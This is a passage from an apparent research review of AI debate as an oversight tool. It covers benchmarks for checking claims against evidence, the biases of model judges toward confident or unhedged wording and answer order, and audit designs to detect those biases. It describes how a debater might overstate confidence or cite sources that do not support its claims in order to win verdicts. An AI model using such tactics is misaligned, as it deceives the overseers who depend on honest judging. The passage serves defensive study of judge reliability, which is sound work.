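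The researchers trained a fairly small model, with eight billion parameters, to predict the overstatement scores. Its predictions differed from the averaged labels by 0.153 on average. Their concordance, which equals 1 for identical scores and falls if predictions are consistently too high or too low, was 0.58. The best models without this training reached 0.49. The same model trained on text alone reached 0.53, so figures and tables helped. These results show that a model can learn to imitate the labelling panel, but they don't show that it can match careful human readers.

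A small case study by James and colleagues is closer to the problem of a debater's wording. They rewrote a claim from one paper in several strengths and kept the evidence the same. A version in which the researchers "formally prove" an effect scored 0.85, one with a "consistent" effect scored 0.6, and one beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The scores fell as the wording became more cautious, as they should.

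However, the versions also differ in content. "Formally prove" claims that a mathematical proof exists, and the most cautious version says only that the effect is one of several. A checker could therefore rank them correctly by comparing their content with the evidence, even if it ignored how certain each version sounded. A cleaner test would state the same claim at 60%, 75% and 90% confidence.

The scores are also not probabilities, so a score of 0.6 doesn't correspond to any particular drop in the debater's confidence. To use them in a debate, the judge would need examples of claims to which careful readers had given both an overstatement score and a probability. The checker doesn't test whether the paper's results are reliable, so a modest summary of a badly run trial would score well.

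### Models exaggerate what their sources cover

A debater can overstate its evidence even without a reward for winning. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked language models whether research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training, and the searches excluded the papers that answered them. One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6-Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a study that had tested different privacy settings with much more history for each user.

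Zyskind graded how closely each cited paper addressed the question, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (answers the question). A grade of 3 means one core part differs, such as the method or the outcome, and 2 means several do. The test compares the grade implied by the model's answer with the grade from an independent check. On the forty new questions, the answers presented a paper as a near match (grade 3 or 4) in 43 cases. In 34 of these, the independent check graded the paper 2 or lower.

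When asked to check each paper separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger test, Zyskind altered questions that published papers had answered. The models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims about questions with larger changes. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims about questions with one changed part, so they had not simply become suspicious of every citation.

The separate check asked a narrower question than the original answer did, used a fresh session and usually supplied the full text of the paper. Zyskind's comparison doesn't establish which of these differences mattered most. A model might have found the mismatch simply by reading more of the paper. The labels also need some caution, because GPT-6-Astra, the AI model that made the independent assessments, was one of the systems under test. With that model's own answers excluded, the other systems still rejected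 25 of 28 wrong claims about the new questions.

The errors suggest that a judge should first check closely related sources, which seem more likely to be overstated than distant ones. Of the 138 wrong claims, 109 concerned the paper from which Zyskind had built the altered question. When a paper differed in several core parts, models called it a near match 48% of the time if it was that original paper and 6% of the time otherwise. In the medical debate, a debater would be more likely to exaggerate a trial of the same drug in younger patients than a trial of a different drug.

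A claim that a paper nearly matches a question is more likely to be wrong when true near matches are rare. Models described between 18% and 24% of papers that differed from the question in several ways as near matches, whether the question was close to published work or far from it. Questions further from published work had fewer true near matches, so a larger share of the near-match claims about them was wrong. The hard questions researchers want debate for may often lack a source that answers them directly. A debater's claim to have found one would then deserve more scrutiny than the same claim on an easy question.

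Zyskind also compared the models' overall answers with separate yes-or-no judgments. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the new questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. With the same papers supplied to all six systems, telling models to state their judgment first raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63%, while building the answer from the separate judgment and paper checks raised it to 92%.

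A debate judge could do something similar by giving a fresh copy of a model only the claim and the source. Zyskind's models were ordinary assistants that weren't rewarded for exaggerating. A debater trained to win might defend its citations even in a separate session, so the judge would do better to use a model whose reward doesn't depend on the verdict.

### Missing support is harder to detect than contradiction

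A source can fail to support a claim by contradicting it or by not addressing it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, test both cases with a legal benchmark called PARCEL. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation in parentheses, such as "holding that the evidence was admissible". The benchmark contains 3,396 such explanations of decisions by New York's highest court. The decisions support a quarter of these explanations, contradict half, and do not address the claims in the rest.

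A language model wrote the claims from the full decisions. It created contradictions by reversing outcomes, changing conditions, swapping names or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. It created unsupported claims by adding a precedent the court had not cited, a plausible procedural detail, or an argument the court had not discussed. Each claim's label is the type the model was told to write, not a lawyer's judgment of the finished claim.

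Seven models then received each decision in full and classified the claims. On average, they accepted 15.4% of the unaddressed claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Invented precedents were the hardest to classify, at 72% correct, and altered conditions were the easiest, at 97%. A plausible reason is that a checker can recognise a contradiction from one passage, but has to search the whole decision to establish that something is missing.

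One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for much of the difference. It accepted 48.8% of the unaddressed claims. Without it, the average for unaddressed claims falls to 9.9%, while the average for contradicted claims stays at 4.3%. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7% of unaddressed claims and 3.4% of contradicted ones. This may overstate its accuracy, because Demir and Canbaz also used it to prepare the dataset. Still, the other models' results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from particular models rather than from the task.

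The strict definition of support also affects the error rate. One claim described a case as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision mentioned only the section of traffic law that the defendant had violated. Most models accepted the description, which was legally accurate. The benchmark counts this as a mistake because the decision neither used those words nor explained the section. A debate judge would make the same mistake by crediting a source with information that came from somewhere else, even if that information is true.

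The rates may be too optimistic for debates because nobody wrote the claims to defeat a particular checker. A debater can try several unsupported claims in private and use one that passes. If each claim independently had a 15.4% chance of passing, a debater who tried five would have a 57% chance of finding at least one that passed. Using several different models as checkers would make this harder. All seven models misjudged only eight of the 3,396 claims, while at least three misjudged 290.

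### Agreement between checkers and annotators

The overstatement and literature studies rely mainly on labels from other models, so they don't establish how well the checkers agree with people. James and colleagues asked two evaluators with doctoral-level training to rate 30 claims and their evidence, a small sample for a dataset of more than ten thousand. These ratings agreed with the models' scores at 0.62 on Krippendorff's *α*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

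In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) study papers written by AI research agents, which run experiments and report the results. Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for each number's source in the agent's files. Of the 211 that reported results, annotators traced 158 to the right experiment but could not do so for the other 53. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different model, a single run instead of an average, or a standard deviation instead of a mean.

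A misattributed number is like a genuine quotation that doesn't support the claim it's cited for. A program that checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The medical debater could pass the same kind of check by citing a true 30% reduction in strokes that applied only to younger patients.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that needs no language model. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to that number in the agent's files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it fits better than all of them. In one paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting rather than the reported result, so the checker did not certify it.

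The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. Annotators found that 80 of the 126 numbers it left uncertified were also traceable. Some of these 80 appeared in sentences with many other numbers, which made the context harder to match. A judge that treated every uncertified number as false would therefore reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones. If a checker cannot find support for the medical debater's claim, the judge should ask for the passage before counting the claim against the debater.

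Given the same excerpts as the annotators, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable numbers than the stricter checker did (95%), but it also accepted more of the 53 unsupported ones (19, compared with seven). Both checkers accepted 52 of the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, and 51 of those 52 were traceable. A judge could trust the claims that both checkers accept and read the others more closely.

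Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's *κ*, which corrects for chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction for chance agreement matters because most of the numbers were traceable. A checker that accepted everything would agree with the annotators 75% of the time, yet its *κ* would be zero. The table gives *κ* for the distinction between traceable and untraceable numbers, and for all four labels: traceable, wrong source, not found, and not a claim about results.

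| Comparison | Traceable or not | All four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the human labels | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Two annotators with each other, final labels | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Two annotators with each other, before revisions | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| First annotator with the same person's earlier labels | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Annotators seem to be more reliable than the model, but the size of their advantage is uncertain, and clear rules account for part of it. The model appears far less reliable than a person on the final labels, but the agreement between the two annotators was measured on only 48 numbers. The first annotator also revised four labels after a review with an AI assistant found that they broke the written rules. The second annotator had independently chosen the revised label in all four cases, which supports the changes. The first annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels,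 measured on 20 numbers, was only slightly higher than the model's agreement with people.

Even these annotators had an easier task than a debate judge. They had to decide where a number came from, which one entry in a file could often settle. There is more room for reasonable disagreement about whether a trial justifies 65% or 90% confidence. A checker for that task needs labels from several readers so that the judge can tell overstatement from ordinary disagreement.

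### Debate among copies of one checker

If several copies of a model debate whether evidence supports a claim, they might correct one another's mistakes. *More Debate, Same Evidence* tests this with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat. One looks for flaws in the claim, one defends it, and one checks details such as names and quantities. All three read the same claim and evidence, give a verdict, read one another's arguments and answer again. A fixed rule, based mainly on a majority vote, then combines the verdicts. The debaters here are the checkers, and they assess short claims from existing datasets rather than speeches from another debate.

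Across six datasets with 1,950 examples, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below. The panel did reliably better on two datasets and reliably worse on one, with no clear difference on the other three. The single judge was GPT-5 mini, a different model from the one in the panel, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of debate. The largest gain, on claims about Wikipedia articles, became a small loss when a reasoning model served as the single judge.

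A comparison within the panel is better evidence about the effect of discussion. On another dataset of Wikipedia claims, model copies that could read the earlier arguments were 83.6% accurate, compared with 78.8% when those arguments were hidden. This suggests that discussion can help, although the comparison covers only one dataset.

Compared with the single judge, the panel did worst on scientific claims, the dataset closest to the medical example. It recognised 63% of the supported claims, against 70% for the single judge, and rejected about 91% of the unsupported ones. Such a checker would often penalise a debater whose evidence was sound. The legal models, by contrast, rarely rejected supported claims. A judge therefore needs both of a checker's error rates, for rejecting supported claims and for accepting unsupported ones, before deciding how much weight to give its verdict.

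The panel also had trouble with combined claims. One dataset joined four claims and counted the result as supported only if the evidence supported all four. The panel recognised 3.8% of the fully supported combinations, compared with 79.5% of the supported individual claims in the source dataset. If its errors on the four parts had been independent, it would have recognised about 40% of the combinations. This difference is a good reason to split a speech into separate claims before checking it.

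Debate adds less when the copies make the same mistakes. The errors of the defending copy and the detail-checking copy correlated at 0.67 to 0.93 on every dataset, so the two could often outvote the critic while sharing an error. Their second-round arguments mostly repeated material from the first. Rewriting the instructions did not remove the problem, since 49 of 120 test examples stayed wrong under the original instructions and all seven alternatives.

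Copies that read only the medical debater's chosen trial also cannot find the second trial, which had more bleeding. *More Debate, Same Evidence* proposes using different models or giving the checkers different sources, but tests neither.

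## Audits of judges: changing the wording, the order or the comparison

A debater gains by overstating its confidence only if the judge responds to stated confidence. Researchers have tested model judges for this by rewriting an answer to sound more or less certain without changing its content. They have also checked whether a judge's verdicts contradict each other when they repeat a question, reverse the order of two answers or have it compare several answers in pairs. These consistency checks don't require knowing which answer is right.

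### Hedged, plain and emphatic wording

The EMBER benchmark, from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), was an early test of this kind. In its first task, a judge decides whether a model's answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Each of the 2,000 answers comes in a plain version, a hedged version with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", and a strengthened version with a phrase such as "very confidently".

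Even with the reference answer, a judge model may reject correct answers because they are hedged. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording, 91.2% of the strengthened versions and only 73.7% of the hedged ones. For the small model Llama-3-8B, the figures were 95.0%, 90.1% and 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. The wording hardly affected human judges.

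In the second task, the judge sees a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction and chooses between them without a reference answer. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B (first number) and GPT-4o (second number) chose the correct response, in percent.

| Wording of the correct response | Wrong response plain | Wrong response strengthened | Wrong response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.0 / 93.3 | 84.1 / 95.1 | 94.1 / 96.2 |
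| Strengthened | 67.4 / 90.9 | 78.6 / 92.8 | 89.4 / 94.8 |
| Hedged | 46.8 / 88.3 | 52.2 / 90.3 | 78.9 / 93.1 |

A response won most often when it was worded plainly and least often when it was hedged, however the other response was worded. This ranking held for all five judges in the experiment, including GPT-4 Turbo. Both debaters should therefore choose plain statements.

The judges therefore favored a response somewhat less when it was emphatic, but more when it left out a hedge. An honest medical debater who is 65% confident that the drug is safe and effective would say that it "probably" is. Even without emphasis, saying that it "is safe and effective" overstates the debater's belief, and these judges favored that wording.

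Honest hedging can greatly reduce an answer's win rate. With Llama-3-70B as judge, answers from a stronger GPT model beat those from a weaker one 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time once the stronger model's answers contained hedges.

Marking down hedged answers is partly justified when the judge has no reference answer, because people usually hedge when they are less likely to be right. EMBER added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so they carried no information about correctness, but the judge had no way to detect this. The justification doesn't apply to the first task, where the judge had a reference answer.

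### Confidence as a tie-breaker

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, found that much of the penalty for hedging can come from badly written hedges. They tested GPT-4o mini on short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In a pilot with 80 items, the judge accepted 95% of the correct plain answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. Some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After Datta and Baitalik fixed the wording and expanded the test to 5,120 items, the judge accepted more than 99.8% of the correct answers in both styles.

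The preference for plain wording returned when the judge compared two answers directly:

| Comparison (1,280 pairs each) | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, plain answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge could declare a tie and usually did when both answers were wrong. When both were correct, it almost always chose the plainly worded one, perhaps because its wording was closer to the reference answer. It hardly ever chose a wrong answer over a correct one because of style.

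This is less reassuring for debate, because the questions were easy and the judge had the reference answer, which a debate judge lacks. A debate judge that can't tell which side is right may find the two equally good, and in that situation wording decided almost every verdict.

The experiment covers only one judge and no strengthened answers. EMBER leaves out numerical confidence. Neither shows how a judge would respond if the medical debater changed "65%" to "90%".

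### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) uses a setting closer to debate. One copy of a model explains the correct answer to a question in a neutral tone. A second copy defends a false answer in emotive language and must not express doubt. Neither replies to the other. A third copy reads both statements, picks one and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.

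The persuasion override rate (POR) is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. A second measure, the confidence-weighted rate (CW-POR), gives more weight to verdicts in which the judge was confident:

CW-POR = (sum of *c* over the wrong verdicts) / (sum of *c* over all verdicts)

The confidence *c* is the judge's rating divided by five, multiplied by the token probability the model assigns to its choice. For example, a rating of 4 and a token probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

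If *c* is 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 in four debates and the judge is wrong only in the first, the POR is 25% and the CW-POR is 0.9/2.5 = 36%. If the judge is wrong only in the last, the POR is still 25%, but the CW-POR is 0.4/2.5 = 16%. The weighted rate is higher than the plain rate whenever the judge is more confident, on average, in its mistakes than in all its verdicts.

CW-POR does not measure calibration. If two judges were each wrong a quarter of the time, both would have a CW-POR of 25%, even if one always reported full confidence and the other always reported half confidence.

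Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and limited the statements to between 30 and 300 words. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest at 90 to 120 words. With longer statements, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Judges usually reported less confidence when they were wrong, but Phi-4's reported confidence remained quite high. Most models had a higher weighted rate on ordinary questions than on questions designed to mislead language models.

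These results show that a forceful false argument can persuade small judges, but not that its confidence persuaded them. The false side was emotive as well as confident, while the true side had to stay neutral. The results lack a comparison in which the correct answer gets the forceful style in half of the debates. Tests that changed only the wording suggest that a debater gains by removing hedges and loses slightly by adding emphasis.

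### Repeating the question and reversing the order

The simplest audit is to give a judge the same transcript and question twice. If the verdict changes, the judge is partly answering at random. A second audit is to reverse the order of the two answers. If the judge chooses whichever answer comes first both times, it has responded to position rather than content.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) applied both audits to 16 judges, including models released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs when the answers were swapped. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong, the figure was 17%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench.

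Repetition alone would have missed some of the worst judges, because a judge that always favoured the first speaker would have perfect test-retest reliability. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of any judge in Norman and colleagues' study, at 0.992, where 1 means that repeated verdicts always agree. It also had one of the strongest position biases, at 19.2 percentage points. They measure this bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

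The bias figure alone can also mislead, because a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others may have no net bias and still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. An audit should therefore report how often verdicts flip as well as the direction. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repetitions, both orders, and two benchmarks of different kinds. They turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently.

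### A cycle among three speeches

With three or more answers, an audit can also check whether a judge's preferences fit into a ranking. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a judge compare every pair of answers in both orders. When answer *i* comes first and *j* second, they set *y*_ij to 1 if the judge prefers *i*, −1 if it prefers *j*, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge has *y*_ij = −*y*_ji.

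Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs that violate this:

IPI = (number of pairs with *y*_ij ≠ −*y*_ji) / (number of pairs)

Total-order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before all of them fitted a single ranking, with ties allowed:

TOV = minimum over all rankings of the number of verdicts with *y*_ij ≠ *p*_ij

Here *p*_ij is the verdict that the ranking implies. The sum counts both orders, so each pair contributes two verdicts.

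A judge might prefer speech A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever speech comes first. Its instability is zero because reversing the order never changes a preference. But no ranking fits all three preferences. The ranking A, B, C fits the first two but requires A to beat C. The judge compared A and C twice, once in each order, so two verdicts would have to change, and the TOV is 2.

The table compares this judge with two others.

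| How the judge decides | IPI | TOV |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0 | 2 |
| The first speech always wins | 1 | 3 |
| The speech with the highest stated confidence always wins | 0 | 0 |

A judge that always picks the debater who states the most confidence gets a perfect score on audits of order, repetition and cycles, although it ignores the arguments and the evidence. Its verdicts stay the same when the order changes or the question is repeated, and they can't form a cycle because confidence levels can't. The same is true of a judge that always picks the longest speech, or one with a fixed misconception about the subject. These audits can reveal that a judge is unreliable, but a judge can pass all of them and be consistently wrong. Only a change in the wording would expose the judge that follows stated confidence.

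In practice, more consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across thirteen judges, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between instability and the error rate on a benchmark with known answers. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was unstable on 7.2% of the pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25.0% when one model had written all six answers.

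Most of the violations came from the order of the answers rather than true cycles. Every unstable pair requires at least one change, and six answers form 15 pairs, so the average TOV must be at least 15 times the average IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set, this minimum is 3.75 and the measured TOV was 4.08.

Feng and colleagues reduced the instability by having the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. This cut IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, which suggests that judges sometimes change their standards from one pair to the next. Combining the verdicts of different models usually helped a little, but letting several copies of one model discuss the verdict often increased instability. For one small Qwen model, it rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easier set.

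### Ties and close pairs

Many evaluations handle position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. This creates another kind of contradiction, in which A may tie with B and B with C, yet the judge prefers A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that most violations of transitivity involve ties like these.

Their method uses the probabilities behind the verdict instead of the verdict alone:

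1. The judge compares A and B in both orders.
2. For each order, the method reads the probabilities that the model gives to "A wins", "B wins" and "tie".
3. It adds the two probabilities for each outcome and picks the outcome with the largest sum.

Suppose a judge gives A 60%, B 30% and a tie 10% in one order, and A 35%, B 55% and a tie 10% in the other. The usual procedure records a tie because the winner has changed. TrustJudge adds the percentages from the two orders, gets 95 for A, 85 for B and 20 for a tie, and chooses A.

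A judge that must give whole-number scores from 1 to 5 may give two speeches a 4 and then prefer one of them in a direct comparison. TrustJudge asks for a score out of 100, averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, this reduced the share of pairs with conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.32% to 14.89%. For groups of five answers, the share with a transitivity violation fell from 15.22% to 4.40%.

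Some of this improvement is automatic, since a method that produces fewer ties has fewer contradictions between ties. The method also matched the reference verdicts 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points more often. But that measure counts a tie as an error whenever the reference prefers one answer, so breaking the ties at random would also have raised the agreement rate.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, question whether such contradictions are always faults. A judge may miss a small difference between A and B or between B and C but detect the larger one between A and C. Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency is expected for close pairs and does little damage when the aim is to rank many texts.

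Their argument uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a strength *θ*. The probability that text *i* beats text *j* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*_i − *θ*_j))

If two texts differ in strength by 0.2, the stronger one wins 55% of the time, so two independent verdicts disagree in almost half of all cases. If they differ by 3, the stronger one wins 95% of the time and two verdicts disagree in only 9% of cases. Frequent changes of verdict are therefore much more likely to indicate a real problem with the judge when the difference in strength is large.

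Brocai and Becker tested six small models on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Across the twelve combinations of model and text collection, the accuracy of a judge's ranking correlated at 0.897 with its consistency on pairs that people rated far apart. The correlation with consistency on all pairs was 0.559, too weak to be reliable with twelve data points. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict after an order swap on only 22% of the school-text pairs, but its ranking was almost as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which gave the same verdict on 78%.

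This defence applies less well to debates. A ranking averages many comparisons, so errors on close pairs can cancel out, but a debate has a single verdict. Two speeches can also be equally persuasive when one answer is true and the other false. The judge's decision matters most in those debates, and if swapping the speeches changes the verdict, their order may have decided the outcome.

### The judge's own confidence

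A judge that is often wrong could still be useful if it reported low confidence in its less reliable verdicts. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the confidence of 14 models on JudgeBench in three ways. They asked each judge to state its confidence as a number, asked for the verdict ten times and took the share that agreed with the majority, and read the token probabilities of the final choice.

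Most of the models were overconfident, especially near the top of the scale. When models reported their own confidence, the expected calibration error was 0.12 for DeepSeek-R1, one of the better judges, and 0.39 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error was higher, at 0.47, when confidence was measured as the share of ten verdicts that agreed, and 0.45 when it was measured from token probabilities.

The exact figures should be treated with caution. Tian and colleagues report accuracies of 49.7% for GPT-4o and 20.3% for Mistral Nemo on a choice between two answers, where guessing would give 50%. Norman and colleagues report 66.7% for GPT-4o on the same benchmark, excluding ties. If the lower figures count ties or inconsistent answers as errors, part of the apparent overconfidence comes from the scoring.

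Another approach ignores what the judge says about its confidence and relies on its past errors. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, use conformal prediction, which turns a single score into a set of plausible scores:

1. Collect examples that both the judge and people have scored from 1 to 5.
2. Calculate the distance between the two scores for each example and sort the distances.
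3. Choose a cutoff that covers the desired share of the examples, such as 90%, with a small correction for the size of the sample.
4. For a new example, include every score within that distance of the judge's score.

With 19 examples and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 18th smallest distance. If that distance is 1, a judge's score of 4 becomes the set 3, 4 and 5. The set contains the human score at least 90% of the time on average, if the new examples resemble the old ones.

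Gupta and Kumar tested four judges on summaries of news articles. Wider sets of scores went with larger errors, with a correlation of 0.576 across all judges and criteria, but within a single criterion the correlation was only between −0.01 and 0.34. This is because each judge has one cutoff per criterion, so the width of its sets changes only when the end of the scale cuts them off. With a cutoff of 1, a score of 5 gives a set of two scores and a score of 3 gives a set of three, however difficult the summary is. The width mainly shows which criteria a judge handles badly. On average, the sets contained about three scores for relevance but almost all five for fluency, so the judge's fluency scores were almost uninformative.

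In a debate about a factual claim, the set could contain "true", "false" or both. If it contained both, the case would go to a person. The guarantee would require past debates with known answers, and it would not hold if the new questions were harder than the old ones, as they would be where researchers want to use debate.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk of an individual verdict without any known answers. Their method, SCUR, needs a panel of judges. It learns each judge's habits from other items and then predicts each verdict from those of the rest of the panel. Three signals raise the estimated risk:

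- The predictions do not clearly favour either answer.
- A judge is itself unsure, or its confidence conflicts with the prediction.
- Changing the order of the answers or the instructions tends to change the probabilities a lot.

The method converts each signal into a percentile *z* by comparing it with other unlabelled items, and combines the three:

risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)(1 − *z*₃)]^(1/3)

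If the percentiles are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.95, the risk is 0.72, well above their average of 0.55. One very unusual signal can therefore trigger the alarm even if the other two look normal.

On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the panel's majority was wrong on 34.3% of the items. It was wrong on 19.5% of the half with the lowest estimated risk, so its error rate on the other half must have been about 49%, close to guessing. The method worked better on multiple-choice questions, where the error rate was 23.0% overall and 6.2% in the lower-risk half. People could use the risk estimates to decide which verdicts to review first, but many of the low-risk verdicts on Chatbot Arena were still wrong.

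Judges with similar training can make the same mistake. If they all prefer confident speeches, their agreement makes the verdict look reliable. The third signal can reveal this only if one of the changes affects the shared preference. Ba and colleagues' examples change the order and the scoring instructions, but not the stated confidence.

### An audit for debates

Most of these experiments use short, separate answers. Speeches in a debate refer to one another, so an experimenter has to adapt the changes to wording, order or comparison.

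| Change | What stays the same | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the verdict | The whole transcript | The verdict stays the same | Random variation |
| Swap the speakers' order | The answers and arguments | The same answer wins | A preference for a position or label |
| Swap the debaters' sides | The question and the debaters | The same answer wins | A preference for one debater's skill or style |
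| Remove statements of confidence | The claims and evidence | The verdict changes little | Reliance on how sure the debater sounds |
| Restate confidence at another level | The claims and evidence | The verdict changes little | A reward for overstatement |

An audit starts by giving the judge the same input repeatedly, to get a baseline for how often its verdicts change. If 8% of verdicts change on identical input, a similar rate after an order swap is not evidence of position bias unless the changes favour one position.

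Reversing the order is easy if both debaters write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round. The experimenter can then swap the speeches and the labels "A" and "B" within each round. If the second speaker replies to the first, swapping would put the reply before the statement it answers, so the debaters would have to hold the debate again in the new order. Any change in the judge's verdict could then come from the new speeches as well as the new order.

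Swapping the debaters' sides always requires new speeches, because each debater must now argue against the answer it defended before. If the same debater wins both times, the judge may be rewarding debating skill instead of finding the right answer. One result proves little, since a debater may have found better evidence for one side, but a pattern over many questions would be cause for concern.

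To remove a debater's expressions of confidence from a transcript, experimenters have to delete stated probabilities as well as words such as "clearly" and "probably". They also have to edit the opponent's replies, since "your 90% is too high" would reveal the number. They should keep qualifications that are part of the claim, such as "in people over seventy", because deleting them would change what the debater has to prove.

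Restating confidence needs similar care. If the experimenter changes only the medical debater's 90% to 60%, the number no longer conflicts with the probabilities of the two steps, and a judge that checks coherence would be right to trust the speech more. The experimenter should therefore either leave the step probabilities out of the transcript or change them to fit each stated confidence level.

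If a speech expresses confidence in words, the experimenter has to know what probability readers will take them to mean. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) provides the probabilities that people attach to hedging phrases in seven languages. The experimenter can also ask a separate model what probability a sentence conveys. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with Llama 4 Maverick, which gave phrases such as "almost certain" higher values than "unlikely". The experimenter can use either method to check that a rewritten speech conveys the intended confidence, such as 60%, before the judge sees it.

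The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose that, in an audit of 200 debates, raising a debater's stated confidence from 60% to 90% changes 28 verdicts, 20 in the debater's favour and 8 against. If confidence had no effect, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. The debater gains a net 12 verdicts, which raises its win rate by 6 percentage points for 30 points of extra confidence, a slope of 0.2. Lovén and colleagues' formula gives 5 points of overstatement at this slope, using the same weights that gave 25 points at a slope of 1.

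A slope above zero can be justified. If debaters' 90% claims have been true more often than their 60% claims, a judge should give the higher number some weight. How much weight depends on the debaters' records, so this part of the audit needs some debates with known answers. Those debates can also expose a judge that passes every other test because it makes the same mistake each time.

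## System and training studies: letting confidence and judges decide

Overstated confidence does more harm when a system acts on it automatically. Some multi-agent systems choose the most confident model's answer, so an inflated confidence score can lead to a wrong answer being selected. Some training methods use a judge's verdict as the debaters' reward, which trains the debaters to cause more of the judge's mistakes.

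### Giving the final say to the more confident model

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) introduces ConfMAD, a system in which two different models exchange answers, reasons and confidence scores from 0 to 100. Each model first answers alone, then responds twice more after reading the debate so far. If the models still disagree, the system takes the answer with the higher confidence score.

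Raw scores from two models are hard to compare, because one model's 90% may be worth another's 70%. Platt scaling corrects this with a curve for each model. The researchers collect the model's answers to questions with known solutions and fit

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*As* + *B*))

where *s* is the raw score and *A* and *B* are the values that best match the results. With *A* = 2 and *B* = −1.2, for example, a raw score of 0.9 becomes about 65%, and a raw score of 0.6 becomes 50%.

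As long as *A* is positive, the curve preserves the ranking of a model's own answers. It only changes comparisons between models, so a 90% from this model would now lose to a well-founded 70% from its partner. Two copies of the same model would share a curve, so scaling could not reverse the order of their scores.

The difference between calibrated and raw confidence scores was clearest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 debated 2,000 questions, with confidence computed from the token probabilities of each final answer. Accuracy was 0.835 with scores calibrated by Platt scaling, 0.801 with raw scores and 0.805 with no confidence scores, so the raw scores did not help. After one round of discussion, the correct model had the higher raw score in only 27 of 99 disagreements. With calibrated scores, it had the higher score in 100 of 174, which is better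 but still close to chance.

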